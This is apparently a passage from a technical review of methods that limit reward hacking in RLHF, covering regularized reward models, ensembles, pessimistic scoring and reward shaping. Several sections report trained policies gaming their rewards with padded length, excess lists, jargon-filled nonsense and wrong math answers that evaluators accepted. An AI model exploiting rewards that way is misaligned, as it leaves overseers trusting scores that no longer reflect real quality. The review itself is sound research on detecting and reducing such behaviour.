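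Hong and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy using the model with λ = 0.001. The policy's average response length was 1,337, compared with 2,180 under the plain reward model, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 9.02%, compared with 8.41%. The 7% increase reported in the abstract is relative. The absolute increase is 0.6 percentage points, which chance could easily produce on a benchmark of 805 prompts, so the evidence that the policy became better is much weaker than the evidence that it became more concise.

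Yang and colleagues' Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), an earlier method, protects the hidden states in another way. A reward model starts with a randomly initialized scoring head, and training this head can distort what the language model has already learned. GRM keeps the original word-predicting head beside the scoring head and trains both on the same hidden states:

loss = (1 − α) · preference loss + α · text-generation loss.

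The most stable text-generation loss was −log σ(b · log π(preferred response)), where b is a constant and π is the probability the word-predicting head assigns to the response. This loss helps keep the hidden states useful for writing good responses.

Yang and colleagues motivate this term by imagining a reward model trained against an adversarial policy that seeks high scores under a KL penalty. Substituting the exact optimum for that policy produces a DPO loss and a loss on preferred responses. The derivation motivates the form of the loss but does not guarantee the result, because it treats the policy as determined by the reward, whereas GRM's two heads have separate weights.

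GRM doesn't directly compress or widen the score gaps. It improved accuracy most on data unlike the training set. With 400,000 comparisons and a 2-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 73.2% on held-out comparisons from the training dataset, and from 73.4% to 79.8% on HHH-Alignment, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Freezing the language model and training only the scoring head gave the lowest accuracy on all three test sets, so keeping the original features fixed worked less well than letting them adapt.

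Yang and colleagues also trained proxy reward models on 20,000 comparisons labeled by a gold model, then optimized against these proxies. Under best-of-n with up to 405 samples, gold reward rose by about 1.5 with a 7-billion-parameter GRM proxy and by about 0.5 with a plain one. Under PPO, gold reward began to fall early with the other reward models but kept rising with GRM. When the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, GRM still reached a gold reward above 1.0 without a significant decline.

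### The information bottleneck

Another approach limits how much a reward model can know about each response. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extend a method called InfoRM that they introduced in 2024. InfoRM compresses the response into 128 or 256 numbers, each with a mean μ and a standard deviation s. During training, it draws a random value for each number from the corresponding normal distribution, and a small neural network converts these values into a score. The loss is

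−log σ(r₊ − r₋) + λ · (KL₊ + KL₋),

where KL₊ and KL₋ measure how far the distributions for the two responses are from a standard normal distribution. Each number contributes (μ² + s² − 1 − log s²)/2.

This penalty is zero when μ = 0 and s = 1, because the number is then pure noise. Keeping information about a feature is worthwhile only if it lowers the preference loss by more than it raises the penalty. Weakly supported differences between responses shrink or disappear, which can change both how the responses are ranked and how strongly one is preferred over another.

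Miao and colleagues compared InfoRM with standard reward models built on four language models. On held-out data from the training sets, their accuracy usually differed by at most half a percentage point. On data from elsewhere, InfoRM was more accurate, by 1.2 to 3.8 points on RewardBench and by 0.4 to 1.2 points on RM-Bench.

The effect on policies was larger, at least as judged by GPT-4. With Llama2-7B on helpfulness prompts, the InfoRM policy won 58.5% of comparisons and lost 13.9% against a policy trained with a standard reward model and no KL penalty. But on harmlessness prompts, a standard reward model with a tuned KL penalty beat InfoRM by 37.8% to 29.7% with Qwen2.5-7B, and narrowly with Llama3-8B. For such prompts, adding a KL penalty could help as much as changing the reward model.

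The 2025 version adds a penalty during policy training. Miao and colleagues noticed that responses GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay far from ordinary responses in InfoRM's compressed space. They therefore optimize

reward − γ · √((h − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − m)),

where h is the compressed response, and m and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's compressed responses. The square root is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger if it is in a direction where ordinary responses vary little. With Llama2-7B, adding the penalty beat InfoRM alone by 39.2% to 16.3% on harmlessness prompts but only by 28.2% to 24.2% on prompts asking for help.

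Miao and colleagues call this penalty equivalent to pessimism, which scores a response at the low end of what the reward model's uncertainty allows. Their proof assumes that the reward is linear, r = θ · h, and that the encoder producing h is fixed. Suppose the true weights θ lie within a distance √B of the estimated weights θ̂, measured using Σ. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the lowest possible reward is

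θ̂ · h − √B · √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h).

Measuring h from the average ordinary response gives the Mahalanobis penalty.

The scoring network in the tested method is nonlinear, so the equivalence doesn't strictly apply to it. The proof also treats preferred and rejected responses as independent draws from the starting model, although people selected one over the other and both answer the same prompt. It starts from an objective that uses one worst set of weights for the whole policy, but then finds the worst weights separately for each response, which is more pessimistic. The result is a useful explanation of why penalizing unusual responses might help, but it doesn't show that the penalty is a valid lower bound on human reward.

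### Length, formatting and the identification problem

InfoRM policies wrote shorter responses than policies trained with standard reward models. Miao and colleagues take this as evidence that the bottleneck removes information irrelevant to people's preferences. But if longer responses win more often in the training data, information about length lowers the preference loss whether or not people cared about length itself, and a bottleneck cannot distinguish the two cases. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes that, in its own setting, the surface cues its reward model exploits do predict which response people chose.

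Suppose A, B and C are 100, 200 and 300 words long, and each extra hundred words adds useful detail. People might value the detail, the length or a mixture of the two, and each explanation fits the human rewards of 0, 1 and 2 equally well. This is called an identification problem, because more data of the same kind can't decide between the explanations.

A correction that removes everything correlated with length would give all three responses the same score. The optimum at β = 1 would then be the reference policy, with a mean human reward of 0.50 instead of 1.06. If people valued the detail, the correction would remove a real preference.

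Different comparisons could distinguish between the explanations. Suppose someone pads A to 300 words without adding detail. People who care only about detail would choose the padded version over A half the time, while people who care only about length would choose it 88% of the time. But this test wouldn't show whether people would still prefer length after thinking about it.

ODIN, a method from 2024, gives the reward model two scoring heads to try to separate what Miao and colleagues call length-related features from actual preferences. Training makes one head's scores correlate with length and discourages that correlation in the other. Developers then discard the length head and optimize the policy against the other one. In the example, where length and detail rise together exactly, the remaining head could not both keep the human ranking and be uncorrelated with length.

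A cruder correction divides the reward by the logarithm of the response's length. *BaseReward* found that this alone brought no improvement. Its effect also depends on the sign of the reward, even though the zero point is arbitrary. A score of 2 becomes 0.43 at 100 words and 0.29 at 1,000 words, which penalizes the longer response, but a score of −2 becomes −0.43 and −0.29, which favors it.

*Patterning in Practice* changes the training data instead. It estimates how giving each training pair more weight would affect the reward model's loss on each part of RM-Bench, including the parts where style favors the wrong answer. It then uses these estimates to calculate the weights needed for a desired change in those losses, and retrains the model with them. The method can target formatting as well as length, but someone has to choose the desired change. RM-Bench's standard is correctness regardless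 of style, which may suit a physics question better than a request for a readable summary.

There is evidence that length can stand in for something people want. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tried to imitate a gold reward using simple features. For open-ended questions, their reward was

(words / 100) × (share of three-word sequences that are unique) × (relevance to the question).

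For questions with a constrained answer, they dropped length from the reward and rewarded similarity to a reference answer and lack of repetition. They trained policies on these rewards with PPO and scored the results with a 34-billion-parameter gold model.

The gold reward rose reliably under the full reward. When Kim and Seo rewarded length alone, it rose for about 1,000 steps and then fell. The proxy kept rising on one of their two datasets, and training became unstable on the other. A penalty for repetition delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Rewarding length helped on open-ended questions when responses also had to stay relevant, but it became harmful when a policy could raise its reward through length alone. Applying the same length penalty to every prompt wouldn't account for this difference.

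The policies trained on the full reward were competitive with those trained on strong open reward models, even though the reward used no preference data directly. However, the gold model was trained on AI feedback, and it may share the length bias that Kim and Seo studied. Their result shows that length and relevance can reproduce much of what a strong reward model measures, but it doesn't show that people want longer answers.

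Other evidence supports some correction. Kim and Seo cite research in which crowd workers often judged responses by surface properties such as specificity, while experts paid more attention to factuality and completeness. If developers want the experts' judgement, removing a surface cue could bring the reward closer to it, though the reward would then be less faithful to the people who supplied the labels.

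Evaluations can build in the same choice. The length-controlled win rate that Hong and colleagues used adjusts for the judge's tendency to favor long answers. It can show that a shorter response is no worse after that adjustment, but not whether users would miss the extra material.

### Reducing noise or imposing a view

Some regularizers correct errors that come from having too few labels. Suppose three labelers compare A and B, and each has a 73% chance of choosing B, which corresponds to a true reward gap of 1. All three will choose B 39% of the time, and the plain loss then keeps falling as the gap g between B's reward and A's grows, so it has no finite optimum. Adding g²/2 to the total loss in that case gives a gap of 0.88, close to the true one. With 300 labelers, 73% of whom choose B, the same penalty gives 0.98. The penalty has less effect as the number of labels grows.

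GRM's results fit this pattern. With Mistral 7B, its best text-generation loss raised RewardBench accuracy by about 10 percentage points with 40,000 training comparisons and by about 3 points with 400,000. Policies trained against its proxy reward models also achieved higher gold reward. Reducing estimation error can make a reward both more faithful and more useful to an optimizer, because more of the variance in its scores then reflects real differences between responses.

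Another way to reduce noise is to train the reward model to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase, as Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues did in *reWordBench* (2025). This roughly halved the accuracy lost to altered wording on one difficult part of RewardBench, and it also helped with kinds of alteration absent from training. Policies trained with the regularized reward models won up to 59% of comparisons against those trained with a standard one. The method assumes that wording shouldn't affect the score, which is reasonable for a factual answer but not for a poem.

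By contrast, a correction for length or formatting doesn't weaken as labels accumulate. Even if a million comparisons showed that people prefer detailed answers, training would still penalize ODIN's second head for correlating with length. Such a correction reflects the designer's view of what people should have valued, and only evidence from outside the original comparisons can support it.

A single regularizer can reduce both noise and the influence of style. Sum-to-zero regularization improved agreement with a gold model on unfamiliar responses, as a noise-reducing method should. On RM-Bench, it also gained accuracy where style favored the wrong answer and lost accuracy where style favored the right one. The benchmark weights these two cases equally, but if the more elaborate of a policy's responses is usually the better one, the same change would make the reward less accurate.

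## Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can score a response differently, because training starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order. Some of a reward model's errors are therefore specific to one training run. Developers can reduce these errors by training an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores they combine. They can also make the combined score pessimistic by lowering it when the models disagree, since disagreement is a sign of uncertainty.

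### Building the models

The simplest ensemble is several copies of one pretrained language model, each fine-tuned on the same comparisons with a different random seed. The seed sets the initial weights of the scoring head and the order of the data. All the copies inherit what the language model learned in pretraining, including its mistakes. Pretraining a separate language model for each member gives more varied reward models but takes far more compute.

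An ensemble of five reward models also takes about five times as much computation to run as one. Its members can share every layer except their scoring heads, which removes most of the extra computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter model with three separate models, and the resulting policies reached similar gold rewards.

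WARM, which Alexandre Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the weights of several fine-tuned reward models into one model that takes no more compute to run than a single member. Because neural networks aren't linear, its scores only approximate the members' average score. The merged model also gives only one score per response, so developers can't use disagreement among the members to make the scores pessimistic.

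In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) average parts of a single model instead. They copy its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, to make eight "experts" per layer. One expert is always active, and a router chooses two, four or six of the other seven for each token. After training the model on comparisons, they merge each layer's eight experts into one by taking a weighted average, which gives the always-active expert a weight of 0.75.

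### Combining the scores

Developers who keep the models separate usually combine their scores in one of three ways, each of which makes a different assumption about errors:

- The mean works best if the models' errors are independent and average zero. A single model that greatly overrates a response still raises the mean.
- The minimum protects against overrating if at least one model doesn't overrate the response. It becomes harsher as the ensemble grows. With independent, normally distributed errors, it is too low by about 1.2 standard deviations on average with five models and 1.5 with ten.
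- The mean minus a multiple of the spread assumes that the models disagree most where they are most likely to be wrong. Researchers measure the spread by the variance or the standard deviation of the scores.

Suppose two models in the three-response example both score A at 0 and B at 1, but one scores C at 2.5 and the other scores it at 0.5. The mean score for C is 1.5, which ranks C above B, as people do. The minimum score for C is 0.5, which ranks it below B. Pessimistic scoring can reverse people's ranking in this way when the models disagree enough about the response people prefer.

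The table shows the optimal policy at β = 1 under each rule. The second-to-last column gives the policy's mean human reward if people do give C a reward of 2. The last column gives it if C is the convincing but wrong answer from the discussion of overoptimization, with a true reward of 0.

| Rule | Score of B | Score of C | Probability of C | Human reward if C is worth 2 | Human reward if C is worth 0 |
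|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1.5 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who chooses how likely each of the possible scores is, in order to make the expected reward as low as possible. The adversary pays a cost of β times the KL divergence from the distribution that the ensemble suggests. The resulting pessimistic reward is

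−β · log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E averages over the models' scores. When β is large, the adversary can change little and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, it gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

Hahami and colleagues use the same β here as in the policy's KL penalty, though they note that the two could differ. A smaller β therefore lets the policy move further from the reference policy and also makes the scores more pessimistic. In the example, C scores 1.07 at β = 1, just above B, but B scores higher when β is below about 0.82.

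The version with variance is less reliable in small ensembles. With five models, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of its true value. The penalty can also be unreasonably large. At β = 0.25, C's penalized score is −0.5, although neither model scored C below 0.5.

### Protection or bias towards familiar responses

The argument for pessimism is that optimization favors overrated responses, which are more common where comparisons are scarce. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify pessimism, and Hahami and colleagues also give a Bayesian derivation that raises the scores of uncertain responses instead of lowering them.

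The benefit of a pessimistic score depends on how often an uncertain response turns out to be good. In the table, using the minimum instead of the mean raises human reward by 0.08 points if C is bad and lowers it by 0.19 if C is good, so the minimum does better on average only if the chance that C is good is below about 29%. At β = 0.25, where the policy concentrates more heavily on its top-scored response, that threshold rises to about 48%. Pessimism is more useful when optimization is strong and most of the responses the models disagree about are bad.

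When many unfamiliar responses are good, pessimism becomes a bias towards familiar ones. The models may disagree about an original poem because their training comparisons included nothing like it, yet score a conventional poem consistently. Taking the minimum score then favors the conventional poem without any evidence that people prefer it. New comparisons that include original poems could correct the models' scores, whereas a larger penalty for disagreement would leave those scores unchanged.

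Sparse data can also make good responses look bad, since a single comparison may favor the worse of two responses. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) proves that DPO and several related methods are vulnerable to both kinds of error. One of its constructions has three options with rewards between 0 and 1, and the data cover the best option well but barely cover a bad one. The trained policy then earns at least 0.15 less than the best available policy with a probability of at least about 10%.

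In Rashidinejad and Tian's other construction, the starting policy is already the best available, but the data rarely include its best option. Training on an unlucky label can then make the policy worse. Standard pessimistic methods don't prevent this, because they guarantee only that the trained policy will do about as well as the best policy that the data cover well. Rashidinejad and Tian use a pessimistic objective to guard against overrated options. For this second problem, they adjust the preference labels during training so that unreliable comparisons have less and less influence.

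DPO-style methods can also be pessimistic. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) treats β · log(π/π_ref) from each of several trained policies as an estimate of the reward. It adjusts the estimates to a common zero point for each prompt, then uses the lowest.

### Early tests with synthetic and human labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the three combination rules using the gold-model setup of Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The researchers flipped 25% of the labels in one version of the data to imitate disagreement among human labelers. They trained ensembles of five proxies that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Most experiments used proxies with 44 million parameters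 and a policy with 1.4 billion.

Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, all three rules raised the final gold reward above the average for single proxies, by about 30% with clean labels and by up to 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

Under PPO, the two pessimistic rules only reduced overoptimization, but adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold reward. With a single proxy, eliminating it took a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. With noisy labels, variance between the proxies grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized their mean, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty. Optimizing the mean had evidently moved the policy towards responses that some proxies overrated.

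Coste and colleagues' setup favors ensembles because its label noise comes from random flips. The flips don't depend on what a response says, so they don't teach every proxy the same mistaken preference. Human labels can, for example if labelers consistently choose longer answers for the wrong reasons.

*Helping or Herding?* used human comparisons for two of its three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and continuing conversations with an assistant. In the third task, summarizing news articles, the reward measured factual consistency. The Google researchers pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. They grouped the resulting 25 reward models per task and size into ensembles of five whose members differed in either their pretraining or their fine-tuning seeds.

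For a given task and size, the 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data, but they differed greatly in how they scored the responses that optimization favors. On the Reddit and assistant tasks, two models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses from the same 16 more than half the time.

On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. Averaging five models raised this to 87.3% when they had different fine-tuning seeds and to 90% when they had different pretraining seeds. In policy training, the larger model's score fell most often with single models and least often with ensembles that varied in pretraining. The larger model had been trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it may have shared their errors. Ensembles also did better under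 a separate judge, the language model PaLM 2, but its judgments showed more overoptimization.

The combination rule mattered less than the diversity of the models. In the Google experiments, the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, had five models choose from 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school math problems. The mean chose a correct answer 10.0% of the time and the minimum 10.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Using all five models raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points over the average single model (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of problems, so this was a weak test of which rule is best.

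Coste and colleagues probably found a clearer advantage for pessimism partly because they optimized much harder, with up to 12,500 samples instead of 64 or fewer.

### Merged experts

Fu and Xue trained a 1.1-billion-parameter policy with PPO against their merged reward model. When four or six routed experts were active during training, the merged model generally produced higher gold rewards than ensembles of four separate models or a WARM average of three. Gold reward still fell after its peak, but it ended well above the result for an ordinary reward model.

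The advantage was smaller when GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. The policy trained with the six-expert version won 22.0% of comparisons against the policy trained on an ensemble's mean, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. The policy trained with the four-expert version won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. The merged model's clearest benefit was speed. It took 382 milliseconds to score a batch, the same as an ordinary reward model, while the ensemble took 1,544 milliseconds.

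The reward models in this test were weak. The ordinary one agreed with people on only 44.6% of helpfulness comparisons, worse than guessing, and the best merged model agreed on 57.6%. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so it could have missed errors they shared.

### Errors that every model shares

In the Google experiments, all members of an ensemble could reward the same undesirable habits. An assistant trained on an ensemble's mean score came to format about 50% of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the human data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter news summaries with fewer numbers, which gave them fewer chances to make errors. Even reward models with different pretraining seeds extrapolated in the same way from similar data.

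Suppose each of J models has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their mean score is then

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J).

Averaging five models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and adding more models can't bring it below 50%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among the errors of nine language models used as judges, which made them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than 0.1%.

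Stronger optimization can cancel the benefit of an ensemble. If the errors are no more prone to extremes than a normal distribution, Afrin and Shihab prove that best-of-n overstates the quality of its chosen response by at most √(2v · log n) on average, where v is the variance of the error in the mean score. The bound excludes any error that is the same for every response to the prompt, since it doesn't affect the choice. Halving v has the same effect on the bound as replacing n with its square root. Even an ensemble of unlimited size, if its members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, therefore has the same bound at n = 1,024 as a single model at n = 32.

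Disagreement between the models cannot reveal an error they share. If both models score C at 2, people may also give it 2, or they may give it 0 and both models may overrate it. The models' scores are the same either way, so combining them cannot distinguish the two cases. That requires outside evidence, such as a human judgement or a checkable answer.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that when n reward models are averaged, the gap between the policy's true reward and the best achievable shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, so halving the gap takes four times as many models. But the proof assumes that the models' errors average to zero over possible training runs. Changing only the random seed doesn't ensure this, because every run uses the same comparisons. If those comparisons favor padded answers, averaging more models measures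 that preference more precisely but doesn't remove it.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) found that a group of quite different models failed as evaluators because they shared errors. They trained a language model on grade-school math problems without showing it the correct answers. The reward was the average log-probability that four evaluators gave to "Yes" when asked whether the trained model's answer was correct. One evaluator was the model in training, and the other three were fixed models from different developers.

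The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. Then accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had found patterns of reasoning that most evaluators accepted even when the answer was wrong. Averaging log-probabilities is already somewhat pessimistic. If three evaluators put the chance of a correct answer at 99% and one puts it at 1%, the result is equivalent to 31%, while the ordinary average is about 75%. But this pessimism gave little protection once the evaluators agreed.

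A small amount of outside evidence worked better. In a separate run in which the model's only evaluator was itself, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 1% of the problems. This largely prevented the collapse, and accuracy remained stable when they included the answer for 10%.

Ensembles also fail to detect disagreement among people when every member learns from the same pooled labels. When people are evenly split between B and C, models trained on enough data all score the two about equally, so a pessimistic rule applies almost no penalty. Coste and colleagues flip labels to model human disagreement as random error around one correct ranking, so their results don't show how ensembles handle real differences in preference.

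### Effects on reward variance

Combining models may also make a reward easier to optimize. Suppose one model matches the human scores of 0, 1 and 2 in the three-response example, while another gives every response 0. Their mean has a reward variance of 0.11 under the reference policy, a quarter of the first model's 0.45. If the second model distinguishes responses on other prompts where the first scores them equally, the mean provides some signal on both sets of prompts.

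This gain is limited because the variance of an average cannot exceed the average variance of its members. Averaging can still raise the share of variance that reflects real quality by canceling independent errors. Pessimism can instead lower the reward variance. In the earlier example, where the models disagree about C, the mean has a reward variance of 0.32 and the minimum has 0.20. Coste and colleagues measured variance between models, not between responses, so their experiments don't show whether ensembles speed up training in this way.

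## Reshaping the score before optimization

Developers can also keep a single reward model and transform its score before the optimizer uses it. This takes almost no compute and requires no retraining. Some transformations provably leave the best policy unchanged, but others erase distinctions that people made between responses.

### Potential-based shaping

When a reward arrives only at the end of a long task, the optimizer gets little guidance along the way. Potential-based shaping, the harmless change that EPIC cancels out, can supply intermediate rewards by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step from state s to state s′. Engineers choose the potential Φ to estimate how promising each state is. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the text written so far.

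Over T steps, with each step discounted by a further factor of γ, the added rewards sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate potentials cancel, so if the final state has a potential of zero, the shaping terms sum to −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every response to the prompt. Adding this constant to the reward changes neither the ranking of policies nor the optimum under a KL penalty.

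Shaping can change the optimum if the potential is not zero at the final state. Suppose A, B and C are 100, 200 and 300 words long, γ is 1, and a developer sets the potential to one point per hundred words but doesn't reset it at the end. The human rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become 1, 3 and 5. The gaps double, which changes the optimum as much as halving β would. Setting the final potential to zero subtracts the extra points at the last step.

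In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) learn a potential from comparisons. A small vision language model picks which of two images from a simulated robot task is closer to the goal. They fit a Bradley-Terry model to these labels and set the potential to Φ = 0.9 · σ(score). Reaching the goal earns 1 point and the potential then drops to zero, so the last step still earns at least 0.1. Wrong labels can slow learning, but they can't change which policy is best, as they could if the learned score were the reward itself. This guarantee covers only the best policy, so a misleading potential can still leave a limited training run with a poor one.

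Ordinary bonuses have no such guarantee. Wang, Tang and colleagues point out in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) that a bonus given at every step can favor longer attempts or a delayed finish. They had a language model write bonuses for simple grid-world puzzles. On one puzzle, agents trained with the model's first bonuses succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 64% for agents without bonuses. On a harder puzzle, agents succeeded 2% of the time without bonuses and 98% of the time after the model revised its bonuses using feedback from short training runs. Bonuses that change the goal can therefore be worthwhile when the original reward is almost impossible to find, provided developers check success separately.

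Because potential-based shaping adds the same total to every finished response, it can't widen the gaps between their scores or raise their reward variance.

### Changing the gaps but not the order

A monotone transformation of the reward never reverses the ranking of two responses. If it also creates no ties, best-of-n selects the same responses as before, but the optimum under a KL penalty can change.

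*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) asks which monotone transformation suits Bradley-Terry rewards and arrives at the log-sigmoid,

log σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is a reference score for the prompt. For a response far below the reference score, each extra point of reward adds almost a full point. For one far above it, an extra point adds almost nothing. This favors fixing bad responses over improving good ones.

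The log-sigmoid also changes how several rewards combine. Suppose one response scores 4 points above the reference for helpfulness and 2 points below it for harmlessness, while another scores 1 point above it on both. Their raw totals are equal. If σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that a response is good on one criterion, and the two criteria are independent, adding the logarithms multiplies the probabilities. The first response then has a 12% chance of being good on both criteria, and the second has a 53% chance. The transformation preserves the ranking on each criterion, but the sum of the transformed rewards can rank responses differently from the raw total.

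The table shows the three-response example under common transformations. Min-max scaling maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1. Mean-and-deviation scaling subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The sigmoid scores give the probability that people prefer each response to a random one from the reference policy. For the log-sigmoid, r_ref is the 85th percentile of a normal distribution fitted to the reference policy's scores. The last column shows the result when developers tune β separately for each transformation to reach a KL divergence of 0.30.

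| Transformation | Scores for A, B, C | Probability of C at β = 1 | Mean human reward at β = 1 | KL at β = 1 | Mean human reward at KL = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 1.06 |
| Min-max | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 1.06 |
| Mean and deviation | −0.75, 0.75, 2.24 | 0.51 | 1.35 | 0.65 | 1.06 |
| Log-sigmoid | −1.46, −0.80, −0.37 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 1.06 |
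| Sigmoid | 0.39, 0.62, 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 1.06 |
| Cap at 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| Threshold | 0, 0, 2 | 0.45 | 1.08 | 0.41 | 0.99 |

At β = 1, the transformations lead to very different policies. Most of the difference comes from scale and disappears when β is tuned. The cap and the threshold still do worse after tuning because they create ties. The cap gives B and C the same score, so B stays three times as likely as C, as it was under the reference policy, however small β is. The mean human reward therefore cannot exceed 1.25.

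### Known and estimated rewards

No transformation in the last column beats the human rewards, and none could. Take the optimum for the human rewards at some β, and call its KL divergence K. If another policy had a divergence of at most K and a higher mean human reward, it would also have a higher value of

mean human reward − β · KL,

so the first policy would not have been the optimum. The argument covers a policy trained on any reward, transformed or not. It also works when K is an average over many prompts, so tailoring the transformation to each prompt can't help either.

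Multiplying all rewards by the same positive constant makes no difference when β is adjusted to compensate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes the common practice of adjusting β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target.

The argument fails when the human reward is only estimated. In the earlier example, the rare, bad response D was mistakenly scored 10, which cut the mean human reward to 0.53 at β = 1. Tuning β raises the mean to 0.82 at most, because a larger β also weakens the correct preferences among A, B and C. Capping all scores at 2 raises the mean to 1.06 with β still at 1, because D's probability then stays below 0.1%.

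If developers know only the scores, the best transformation replaces each score with the average human reward of the reference policy's responses with that score. The earlier proof then applies to these averages. If average human reward levels off or falls as the original score rises, the transformed score should do the same, even though a fall changes the original order. But very high scores are rare under the reference policy, so developers have little evidence about what people think of those responses.

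The same transformation can therefore help or harm. In the three-response example, capping scores at 1 lowers mean human reward from 1.06 to 0.81 if C is the best response, and raises it from 0.38 to 0.48 if C is convincing but wrong, with a true reward of 0.

### Sigmoid scores and the question of scale

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several transformations in practice. They recommend a reward that has an upper limit, rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, Preference as Reward, averages

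σ(r − r_ref)

over ten responses from the reference policy, where r_ref is the score of each one. This is the sigmoid in the table above.

They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open language model, with PPO on about 33,000 prompts. The reward model ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly, and the KL coefficient was 0.005. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then compared each trained policy's answers with those of the starting model. The table also gives scores from MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations graded from 0 to 10. The symbols μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the reward model's scores.

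| Score used in training | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no PPO | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Unshaped | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Mean and deviation, (r − μ)/s | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipped to between μ − s and μ + s | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid of the centred reward | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

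In one severe failure, a policy trained on unshaped scores answered a request for slides about chip design in aerospace with nearly meaningless text full of technical terms. Among methods that change the reward model instead of reshaping its score, averaging the weights of five reward models gave a win rate of 60.7%, while ODIN's length correction and an L2 penalty each gave 0%.

Min-max scaling and mean-and-deviation scaling differ only by a shift and a scale factor at any given moment, so both preserve the relative strengths of preferences. Yet the policy trained with one won 67.0% of comparisons, and the policy trained with the other won almost none. Scale is the most likely cause, since the reward has the same shape under both methods. If the scores were normally distributed, the lowest and highest of 33,000 would be about eight standard deviations apart. Min-max scores would then have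 about an eighth of the standard deviation of the other set, so the same KL coefficient would restrain the policy about eight times as strongly.

The sigmoid also shrinks the scores. Near the reference score, an extra point of original reward adds at most 0.25, which is equivalent to raising the KL coefficient from 0.005 to 0.02. Three points above the reference score, an extra point adds only 0.045, equivalent to a coefficient of 0.11. Fu and colleagues found that with unshaped scores, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. A fixed ceiling on the score had a similar effect. The clipping method in the table probably failed because its limits depend on the running mean, so they can rise with the policy's scores.

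Scale therefore probably accounts for most of the improvement over unshaped training, though Fu and colleagues didn't tune the KL coefficient separately for each transformation, which would have settled the question. After one pass through the data, the sigmoid led min-max scaling by only 3.8 points. Its advantage was clearer in a second pass, when the win rate declined under min-max scaling but stayed high under the sigmoid.

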